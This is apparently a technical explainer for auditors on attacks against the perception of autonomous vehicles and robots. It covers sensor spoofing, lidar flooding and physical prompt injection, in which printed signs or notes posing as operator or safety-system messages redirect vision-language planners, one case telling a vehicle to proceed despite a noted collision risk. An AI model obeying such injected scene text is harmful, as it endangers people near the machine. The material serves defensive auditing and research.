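Patterns on real objects can cause misclassification. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier labeled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Such a classifier is only one part of a vehicle, and tests on commercial cars have given much more mixed results. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) note in *CHAI* that small image changes often fail under real-world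 noise, and that patch size and camera angle limit what a patch can do.

### Radar, ultrasonic, satellite and motion sensors

Someone who sends radio signals that imitate radar echoes can create phantom objects or falsify distances, and strong radio noise can hide real objects. Sound can fool ultrasonic sensors in the same ways. In the 2016 conference talk *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Xu and Liu showed radar and ultrasonic attacks on a stationary Tesla Model S. Cars use ultrasonic sensors mainly for parking, so the harm from attacking them is small. It may be larger for a warehouse robot that relies on these sensors near people.

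A false satellite signal makes a receiver calculate a plausible but wrong position. If the position suddenly jumps, sensor fusion will probably reject it, so a careful attacker moves it slowly. *Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) tested this on recorded drives against fusion software that combined satellite, lidar and inertial data. When the lidar estimate briefly became uncertain, the software relied more on the satellite position and the error grew quickly. Given two minutes and the best settings, the attack took the car off the road at least 97% of the time. A real attacker would first have to find those settings, then stay near the car while using them.

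Small gyroscopes measure rotation with a tiny vibrating structure, and sound of the right pitch can shake it. Son and colleagues, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), found that seven of 15 gyroscope models reacted. They also tested two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one crashed in all 20 attempts. The speaker was mounted on the drone, which limits the threat, because sound weakens quickly with distance. But the false readings pass quickly from the gyroscope to the motors, which leaves the rest of the software almost no time to correct them.

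### Written text that a robot obeys

Some newer robots use a vision-language model to choose what to do. The model reads text in the camera image and may wrongly treat a stranger's sign as an instruction. This threat doesn't fit the list of five effects, because the sensor works, the model reads the words correctly, and it may also recognise every obstacle.

Burbano and colleagues tested printed and digitally added signs on four tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights. The table gives the share of images in which the model made the choice the attacker wanted. The first three rows come from images that were not used to design the signs.

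| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car chooses a manoeuvre | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Small robot car, printed sign on the obstacle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |

The second model often chose wrongly without any sign, so an auditor should subtract that baseline before attributing errors to the attack. For the robot car, the team scored the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera. For one photograph, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, but told it to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe, a failure that a test of obstacle detection would have missed.

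Many adversarial signs fail. In one driving scene, a sign failed in one colour scheme but worked in another with the same wording, though overall the wording mattered more than the appearance. A sign designed for a single view of the landing site succeeded on 84% of the images used to design it but only 48% of new ones. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs no prior interaction with the target system. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on a ground vehicle, even as distance, lighting and motion blur varied.

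Robot arms have the same weakness. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed plastic fruit, coloured baskets and a paper note on a table, then asked three models where to put the fruit. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day had no effect.

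Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system worked 57% to 80% of the time on the first two models. Giving the robot a more detailed instruction could make these attacks more likely to succeed. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule always failed when the operator had given no rule, but succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini when the operator had stated one.

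Samarakoon and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found the note mentioned in 99.9% of successful attacks. The success rate is therefore close to the chance that the model mentions the note multiplied by the chance that it then complies. For GPT-4o this is 35.1% × 76.7%, or about 27%. For Qwen it is 24.2% × 20.7%, or about 5%. Qwen was safer because it mentioned the note less often and complied less often when it did. A robot that has to read labels cannot ignore text, so it needs a model that rarely complies with such notes after reading them.

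The study's count of 5,670 trials overstates the evidence, because each combination of note, layout and command ran ten times with settings that make a model answer almost the same way every time. There are only 180 distinct attack cases per model, and no robot arm moved during the trials. OpenAI and Google have released several newer generations of models since the study, so an auditor should repeat the test on the model the robot uses, which requires a printer and a camera.

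### Defences, and attackers who adapt to them

Pulse fingerprinting is a form of signal authentication in which the lidar checks that an echo is its own. It prevented every crash in simulations in 2023, so in 2025 Sato and colleagues designed an adaptive attack to get around it. The lidar has to accept a small error in the gap between two pulses, so if false pulses arrive densely enough, some pair will always fall within that tolerance. The attack concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar scans the object to be hidden, so the attacker must know roughly how the lidar scans. Against the XT32, a model that had caused no crashes in the 2023 simulations, the attack removed 96% of the points in the targeted area.

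The evidence for the adaptive attack was weaker on a moving car. At 60 km/h and more than 50 metres away, the attack completely hid the pedestrian from a second lidar with fingerprinting. Between 20 and 30 metres the experiment shows no effect, because the reported success rate was 50% and the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without an attack.

A fingerprint with more pulses would be harder to match, but eye safety limits the total light a lidar may emit. If each measurement uses N pulses, each pulse gets 1/N of the power, and the range falls to about 1/√N of what a single full-power pulse would reach. Going from two pulses to eight would halve the range, for example from 200 metres to 100.

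*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that also uses two pulses, but varies their relative strength as well as the gap between them. Distance weakens both echoes equally, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same. A false pair has to match both the gap and the ratio. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements succeeded under attack with this check, and none did without it.

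This is promising but early. The team scanned an indoor scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applied the check afterwards to the recorded data. They tested it only against the original flood, not the adaptive one. They also note that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require other defences. A relayed pair could keep both the right gap and the right ratio.

Another option is to detect the attack without trying to undo it. A flooded lidar produces a patch of random scatter that rarely occurs otherwise, and Sato and colleagues suggest that the car should detect this patch and slow down. Detection alone shows that the lidar is blinded in one direction, but not whether someone is standing there. Recovering the scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) points out that the jammed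 points contain almost no structure to recover it from, and uses the sensor's full waveform instead.

Cross-sensor checks compare one sensor with another that the attacker may not have reached. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) use inertial sensors to check the position calculated from lidar data, which detects spoofing and reduces the position error. But some attacks affect two sensors at once. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues (2021) designed objects shaped so that both the camera and the lidar missed them, and reported success rates above 90%.

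Developers must also decide what a car does when its sensors disagree, such as when the camera detects a pedestrian but the lidar detects an empty road. If the car brakes, anyone with a projector can stop it by projecting an image of a person, but if it drives on, anyone who can flood the lidar with light can hide a real pedestrian. Braking is usually the safer error, but not always on a motorway with a truck close behind. An auditor should ask which rule the developer chose and test it against both attacks.

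For learned software, the best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained an image classifier this way. It correctly classified about 87% of clean test images and 46% of attacked ones. Its accuracy on attacked images was far better than an ordinary classifier's, but poor for a safety function. Such training covers only the kinds of attack it includes, so a classifier trained against faint noise may still misclassify an object with a sticker on it.

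Other defences did worse against attacks designed to get around them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven worked mainly by hiding the information that standard attacks use to search for a weakness. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. When a developer reports that a defence stopped all attacks, the auditor should therefore ask whether the testers knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

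For text in the scene, Samarakoon and colleagues compared three defences.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second query that checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering all text is probably the right choice for a robot arm whose task never involves reading text, but it wouldn't work for one that sorts medicine by label. Burbano and colleagues raise the same objection for vehicles, which have to follow a road worker's handheld sign. Nobody can authenticate every road worker in advance, so the model has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. This judgment is much harder to test than a filter.

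### Rating the threats

For cars, the standard for this work is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Its threat analysis starts with an asset, something whose loss or corruption would cause harm, such as the correctness of the lidar's distances. The analyst describes the damage (the car hits a pedestrian) and the threat (someone removes the pedestrian from the lidar data). The analyst then rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe, works out the attack paths, and rates how feasible each one is. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The developer then decides whether to avoid, reduce or accept the risk, or to share it, for example through insurance.

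One way to rate feasibility is to add up points for five kinds of difficulty. An annex to the standard gives an example scale, on which a total of 13 or less means high feasibility and 25 or more means very low. An analyst might score three threats like this:

| Difficulty | Paper note in a robot's workspace | Roadside lidar attack, device built from scratch | Same attack, device bought ready-made |
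|---|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 37 | 12 |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |

The lidar attack's feasibility rating rises from very low to high even though nothing about the car has changed. The rating has to be redone when a device, a published design or a leaked manual makes the attack easier.

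This scale has no separate entries for distance, target movement or duration, so the analyst has to include them under opportunity, expertise or equipment. They can matter a great deal. At 100 metres, for example, an aiming error of one degree misses by 1.7 metres, far more than the width of a lidar. Zhang and colleagues rate attacks by similar properties, including how precisely the attacker controls the error and whether it persists from frame to frame. They consider it difficult to place a phantom within five metres of a car with a modern lidar, but a moving phantom further away may be enough to trigger hard braking.

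The crash simulations give an idea of how long an attack must last. The attack always succeeded against the three lidars without fingerprinting when it began 18 metres out, a distance that a car at 40 km/h covers in 1.6 seconds. The attack must also work in most frames, because tracking can bridge a few missed detections. If frames were independent, an attack that hides an object in 32% of frames would hide it for five frames in a row only 0.3% of the time, compared with 82% for an attack that hides it in 96% of frames. This may explain why fingerprinting prevented every simulated crash in 2023 although the attack still fooled the detector in up to 32% of cases.

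The cost of a laser attack is easy to overestimate. Sato and colleagues put the parts of their roadside system at about $2,300. They also used about $11,400 of laboratory equipment and a laptop, but they expect that a cheap substitute could replace the most expensive instrument. Throwing a rock is cheaper, but they argue that a laser attack could appeal to someone who wants to damage a robotaxi company's reputation, because it targets the driving technology itself.

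Similar perception failures can fall under different standards, depending on their cause. A picture of a person can make a car brake whether it is on the back of a bus, which ISO 21448 covers, or projected by an attacker, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. The perception system receives nearly the same image in both cases. If the team working on ISO 21448 has already found that flat pictures cause braking, the security team should know, because an attacker can trigger that rare event at will.

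## Tracing an input error to a decision

Most errors in sensor data never change what a machine does, and an auditor has to find the few that do. If a detector misses a car in 10% of frames and the camera takes 30 frames per second, it makes 180 such errors for every minute the car is in view. No autonomous car could drive if each of them disturbed the planner. Data from another sensor or the next frame corrects many errors. Others remain but concern an object that would not have affected the path anyway.

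### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues selected 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, and drew a System Error Propagation Graph for each attack. The nodes of the graph are the attack, the errors it causes inside the system, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold before the error can move on. For instance, a false object in the lidar data enters the combined object list only if lidar dominates sensor fusion.

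Each node also has attributes. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error, and intensity is how far the error exceeds ordinary noise. Continuity is low if the error affects a single frame, medium if it affects several unreliably, and high if it affects every frame. Other attributes include how close the error is to the vehicle, whether the vehicle is moving, and whether the error changes over time.

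Each error inherits these attributes from the error before it unless a rule changes them. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets medium continuity at most, but tracking can raise this to high by filling the gaps between those frames. An error needs at least medium continuity to mislead tracking and high continuity to mislead prediction. Only an error close to the vehicle can cause a collision or hard braking, but prediction can turn a medium distance into a close one.

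The last rule explains how a phantom lead vehicle could make a car brake hard. On the direct route through the graph, a lidar attack places the phantom just ahead of the car, which is difficult against a modern lidar. The other route starts with a moving phantom farther ahead. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the phantom appears 40 metres ahead in the next lane, moving forward at 5 m/s. In each frame, the attacker shifts it 15 centimetres towards the car's lane. At ten frames per second, tracking calculates a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s. Prediction uses that speed to place the phantom three metres further over in two seconds. It would then be in the car's lane and 20 metres ahead, so the planner brakes.

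Zhang and colleagues consider this second route achievable with existing equipment, but it may be harder than it looks. In the 2023 lidar tests by Sato and colleagues, false shapes jittered by about 35 centimetres between frames, more than twice the sideways step in this example. With that much jitter, tracking would need many frames to detect the motion.

The graphs led Zhang and colleagues to eight findings:

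| Part of the system | Finding |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Weather, movement and limited knowledge of the target make attacks less precise |
| Fusion | A second sensor often cancels an error, but few attack papers test this |
| Tracking | Many errors have to last for several frames to do harm |
| Tracking and prediction | Both can enlarge an error that is precise and lasts long enough |
| Planning | False or missing objects matter most when they are close |
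| Planning | Indirect errors, such as late detections or misread signs, do harm only in particular traffic situations |
| Localisation | A wrong position also corrupts detection, prediction and planning |
| Whole system | Results from simplified research software may not hold for real systems |

Researchers have shown that small errors can make neural networks mispredict how other cars will move. Baidu's Apollo software uses such a network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on lane information. One published attack shifts the detected position of a parked car to produce a prediction that it will drive off. This would fail against Apollo, which predicts no motion for parked cars.

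Two experts drew each graph separately and then reconciled the two versions. Fifteen security researchers each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. An auditor can use such a graph to see whether an error could reach the brakes, but not to estimate how often it will.

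The graphs cover only attacks, but most of the conditions also apply to ordinary failures. Fog, for example, has nearly perfect continuity but no precision, because it isn't aimed at anything.

### Fusion reduces one error and can increase another

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames and each report a phantom, an object that isn't there, in 1%, and their errors are independent. If the system accepts every object that either sensor reports, it misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames and reports phantoms in about 2%. If it accepts only objects that both report, it reports phantoms in 0.01% of frames but misses the pedestrian in 19%. Most real fusion software weighs its sensors in more complicated ways, but reducing misses still tends to increase phantoms. If fog stops both sensors from detecting the pedestrian at the same time, their errors are no longer independent,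 and the true miss rate under the first rule is far higher than 1%.

An auditor should be careful with success rates from attacks on a single sensor. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. The other 55 may be much weaker against a car with several sensors, or may work just as well if the car relies mostly on the attacked sensor.

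Fusion can also create errors when both sensors are accurate. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in recordings from real drives and fed them to BEVFusion, a widely used detector that combines camera and lidar. The detector put some vehicles in the wrong place and missed one ten metres ahead.

Drones use a similar defence for their motion sensors. Pixhawk flight controllers combine several inertial sensors that resonate at different pitches, so a single tone is less likely to disturb them all.

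### Three detections in five frames

Trackers usually wait for several detections before they report an object. Take one that confirms an object if the detector finds it in at least three of the last five frames. If the detector finds it with probability p in each frame, independently of the other frames, the probability of confirmation is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five detections.

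| Detected in each frame | Confirmed by the tracker |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 16.3% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

The tracker almost always confirms a real car that the detector finds 90% of the time and almost never confirms a phantom that appears 10% of the time, reducing both error rates from 10% to 0.9%. However, it confirms a car at least two frames after the first detection. At ten frames per second and 30 m/s, the car travels six metres in those two frames.

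Even 0.9% would be too many phantoms, since at ten frames per second the tracker would report a phantom in about 300 frames every hour. But random phantoms rarely appear in the same place, and trackers link detections only if their positions fit together, so the chance of confirmation is much lower than the formula gives.

The calculation fails when errors persist across consecutive frames. Suppose a phantom again appears in 10% of frames, but for one continuous second out of every ten. The tracker confirms it at the third frame and reports it in 10% of frames overall instead of 0.9%. Missed detections can persist in the same way. If glare hides a real car for one second out of ten, the detector still finds it in 90% of frames, but the tracker loses it for a second, in which a car at motorway speed travels 30 metres. An average detection rate doesn't distinguish scattered misses from sustained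 ones, so an auditor who gets only that figure should ask for the longest run of consecutive misses.

### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether signs that fool a detector also make a car break traffic rules. They printed stop signs with adversarial patterns from earlier papers, filmed them at a roadside at distances from 45 metres to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed each sign at each distance. Then they simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard control software, and randomly deleted the sign from the car's detections at those rates.

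The most effective attack succeeded against its detector 71% of the time. However, none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at any speed between 25 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) at which the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign.

The 71% figure means very little because it averages nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector, an old model called YOLOv2, didn't find the ordinary sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the adversarial sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. Another attack, on the newer YOLOv3, hid the sign at long range. But a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

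Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for distances at which the detector can already find the sign and the car can still stop. At 35 mph, the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The detector missed one redesigned sign in at least 93% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, and the car drove past it without stopping in all ten runs. On average, the redesign raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points.

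The original attacks can still be harmful. The 20-metre stopping distance assumes hard braking, at 6 m/s². At a gentler 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres, so it must have the sign on its list much earlier, when detections are less reliable. One of the original attacks then caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The original version of a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians also led to collisions in 47% of runs.

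The simulation may also have underestimated the attacks, because it deleted detections independently in each frame. The view of a real sign changes gradually as a car approaches, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The tracking calculation shows that consecutive misses are much more dangerous than scattered ones.

### Tempe, 2018: detected for 5.6 seconds, recognised too late

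On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h. Its system reported no sensor failures, and its radar detected her when the car was more than 100 metres away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed what happened next. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

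| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary and left lane, alternating | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
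| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |

(The car had also begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn, which had nothing to do with her.)

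The system never detected that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

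The design of the braking system made the error fatal. Uber had capped automatic deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. A car at this speed would have travelled about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped. To stop in time within those limits, the system had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, when it was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

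When the system detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had intended as a way to avoid hard stops for false alarms. It did not warn the operator during that second. Because the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system did not brake hard afterwards to reduce the impact speed, and the car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and Uber relied on her to handle emergencies. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking built in by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.

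After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the new software on the recorded sensor data, the software classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was the company's own test, and because the new version included other changes, it is unclear how much each fix contributed.

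A test that scores each frame separately could easily have missed the problem, because the system detected an object in the right place. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues use this crash to argue in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2020) that tests should also consider whether classifications stay consistent over time.

Some trackers still have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded data. The published tracker AB3DMOT dropped the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the prediction software to use. The system still listed the car but no longer predicted where it would go. Apollo and Autoware also consider an object's type when they link detections, so an auditor should test label changes as well as missing objects.

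### An error that stays in the map

A tracker drops a phantom within a fraction of a second after the phantom disappears, but a map can keep the error much longer. Some machines build a map from lidar scans as they drive and use it to work out their position, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). They compare each new scan with the previous one, and small errors add up.

In *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024) attacked this process with random false points. They measured outdoors how many points a laser could inject from up to 40 metres away, then used these measurements in a simulation. The simulated car drove through a city at 11.1 m/s, and a roadside attacker added false points behind it while it covered five metres, or for less than half a second. A system that checks only the area ahead for suspicious points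 would not detect them.

The attack then spread in steps:

1. The false points disturbed the matching of the scans. Buildings kept the map accurate horizontally, but there were few points in the sky and the software had removed most of those on the road, so nothing corrected the vertical errors. A downhill stretch became almost flat in the map.
2. The wrong slope caused a small error in the car's calculated position in each frame. These errors added up after the attack had ended, and 125 metres later the calculated position was five metres too far to the side.
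3. The planner used the false map and position, and its path turned by 3 degrees. Over 35 metres, this moves the car 1.8 metres sideways (35 × sin 3°), enough to enter the opposite lane after about three seconds.

The simulation covered a single scene, and the car had no satellite positioning or inertial sensors. Its planner also ignored lane markings. Fukunaga and Sugawara note that a simple tilt sensor could reveal the false slope, so a car that combines several sensors would probably detect this attack. The simulation still shows why an auditor should keep recording after the input returns to normal, because the sideways error appeared almost entirely after the laser stopped.

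Errors in a car's calculated position can also make accurate detections misleading, because the car uses that position to place other vehicles on the map. Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's calculated position by less than a metre in recorded data. In one case, the prediction software then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although detection and tracking had worked correctly.

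### When there is no list to follow

Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end systems and those built on foundation models, so their graph is of little help with a car whose model plans a path directly from images. An auditor can still change the input and compare the paths. The result is hard to interpret, though, because a damaged image may hide something important or may cause the model to misread what is still visible.

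Guo and Song (2026) separated the two in *Hidden Hazards*. They took 691 scenes from recorded drives in Singapore and Boston, each with a road user in the car's path. They added simulated dirt or glare to the front camera's images, covering the road user in one version and a spot at the same height on the far side of the image in the other. They gave the images to three vision-language-action driving models and checked whether the planned paths overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. The table shows the results for one of the models, AutoVLA, which plans five seconds ahead from the last four frames.

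| Change to the images | Planned paths that collide |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Dirt over the road user | 20.9% |
| The same dirt elsewhere | 16.9% |
| Strong glare over the road user, all four frames | 20.9% |
| The same glare, latest frame only | 16.6% |
| Fog | 20.2% |

Dirt had a clear effect only when it hid the road user. In 92% of the cases where hiding the road user caused a new collision, AutoVLA planned a longer path than before, by 5.4 metres on average. It apparently planned as if the road were empty when the road user was hidden.

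The glare results look much like those of a tracker. The four frames span 1.5 seconds, and if the first three are clean, the model can still use what they show. Guo and Song used this to design a repair that replaces a badly damaged image with the last clean one. On a slightly smaller set of scenes with dirt over the road user, the repair cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0%. But the clean image may be two seconds old, and it won't show a pedestrian who has stepped into the road since then.

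Another model, Qwen-Drive, handled dirt better. It planned to travel about a metre less over five seconds, and its collision rate barely changed. But fog raised that rate by 8.7 percentage points, the largest increase for any model under any condition. Slowing down also did not protect it in real night recordings, where dirt over the road user led to 9 percentage points more collisions than the same dirt elsewhere. So a model that handles one kind of degradation well may handle another badly, and results from one model do not carry over to the next. The fog result is itself uncertain, since fog had no significant effect on either AutoVLA or Qwen-Drive in a second set of scenes.

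The models only planned paths for recorded scenes, so these percentages are not crash rates. No car followed the plans, so a model could not correct a bad one in the next frame. Such tests can also make a model look safer than it is. When an end-to-end planner in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) received blank images, its collision rate on the same dataset rose from 0.09% to only 1.83%. A planner can do well on recorded drives by continuing the car's current motion, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that it used the cameras.

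The harm from late decisions is more visible when the car follows them. *SWIFT* (2026) describes simulator tests in which an end-to-end model's commands took effect after a delay, and the car kept following the previous commands until then. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations.

| Delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 75.6 | 52.1% |
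| 0.5 s | 50.2 | Not given here |
| 1 s | 11.3 | 0.9% |

Sensor degradation does less harm if the model also has a source of information that the degradation can't affect. *PriorEye* (2026) adds stored images of the same location to an end-to-end model's live camera data. This reduced the performance loss under simulated camera damage from 20.6% to 13.9%. Stored images can help the model find the road but can't show whether a pedestrian is there now.

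Some driving models also write out their reasoning, which gives the auditor an intermediate step to inspect between the image and the planned path. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 scenes with eight kinds of sensor corruption. The planned path tended to change more when the corruption also changed the written reasoning. An auditor could therefore use changes in the reasoning to find inputs that deserve a closer look. This correlation doesn't prove that the model chose the path because of what it wrote, and a path can still be wrong when the reasoning stays the same.

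## Setting pass criteria: which perception errors matter

"The car must not hit a stopped truck" is a safety goal, but nobody can test a perception system against it directly. The test needs a number, such as the distance at which the car has to detect the truck. That distance depends on how far the car travels before it can stop.

### From stopping distance to detection range

Suppose a car travels at speed v, takes a time t to start braking, and then brakes at a constant rate b. It stops within

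d = vt + v²/(2b).

The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, so t has to include the delays of the sensor, perception, tracking, planner and brakes. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 10 + 33 = 43 metres to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) it needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres.

In the earlier fog example, with 200 metres of visibility, the lidar's range fell to 61 metres. That is enough to stop from 20 m/s but not from 30 m/s. Setting d to 61 and solving v/2 + v²/12 = 61 gives a maximum safe speed of about 24 m/s, or 87 km/h. A car that relied on this lidar alone and entered the fog at 30 m/s would brake as hard as it could and still hit the truck at almost 19 m/s.

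Even 24 m/s is optimistic. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 20 m/s. If the half second leaves out another 0.2 seconds that the tracker needs to confirm the truck, the limit on a dry road is 23 m/s.

Regulators use the same reasoning. Regulation No. 157 from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. It requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These ranges assume braking at 5 m/s² and, from 80 km/h upwards, allow about half a second between detection and braking. A range of 61 metres would allow a top speed of about 81 km/h. The manufacturer declares the range, and testers check that the car detects a road user at least that far away. The system must also lower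 its top speed when its actual range or braking is worse than declared. It can do this only if it detects the loss.

An end-to-end model may have no object list for the auditor to check for the truck. In that case, the auditor can set a pass criterion for braking instead. At 30 m/s, the car must start braking at least 75 metres before the truck.

### A warehouse cart and a taxiing aircraft

For a slow robot, people's movement can matter more than its own. Suppose a warehouse cart travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds, and brakes at 1.5 m/s² so that its load doesn't slide. It stops in 1.2 metres, which takes 1.3 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 metres in that time, so the cart has to detect the person at least 3.3 metres away. Halving the cart's speed cuts this detection distance to 1.7 metres. At the original speed, another half second of delay, which a large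 model could easily add, increases the detection distance by almost 1.6 metres, more than the cart's stopping distance.

A detection range doesn't specify how reliable the detection has to be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives reliability limits for a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, with three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², the aircraft needs 66 metres to stop. The system looks for signs from 85 metres away, so it has 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find one. It examines 12 images and raises an alert if it detects a sign in enough of them.

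The safety assessment allows the network's misses to cause a lost alert in 4 out of 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each sign because an aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average. The table shows what that limit would mean for a single image if errors in different images were independent. The last column assumes that the detector reports a sign in 1% of images that have none.

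| Images that must show the sign | Misses allowed per image | Chance of a false alert in 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 49% | 11% |
| 3 of 12 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 6 of 12 | 12% | About one in a billion |
| 12 of 12 | 0.002% | Practically none |

Six of 12 would be an excellent choice if the detector's misses were independent, since even a mediocre detector would pass. But the misses will probably come in runs, because the 12 images are nearly identical and, as Pai points out, a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image. In the extreme case where all 12 images share the same error, the detector is allowed to miss only 0.02% of signs, whichever row the designer picks.

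### Average precision

Published detectors rarely come with limits like these. They usually come with a score called average precision, which researchers calculate as follows:

1. Compare each reported box with the real objects. A box counts as correct if its overlap with an object, divided by the total area the two cover together, exceeds a threshold. For cars this is often 70%.
2. Keep only the boxes above some confidence level. Precision is the share of these boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that they find.
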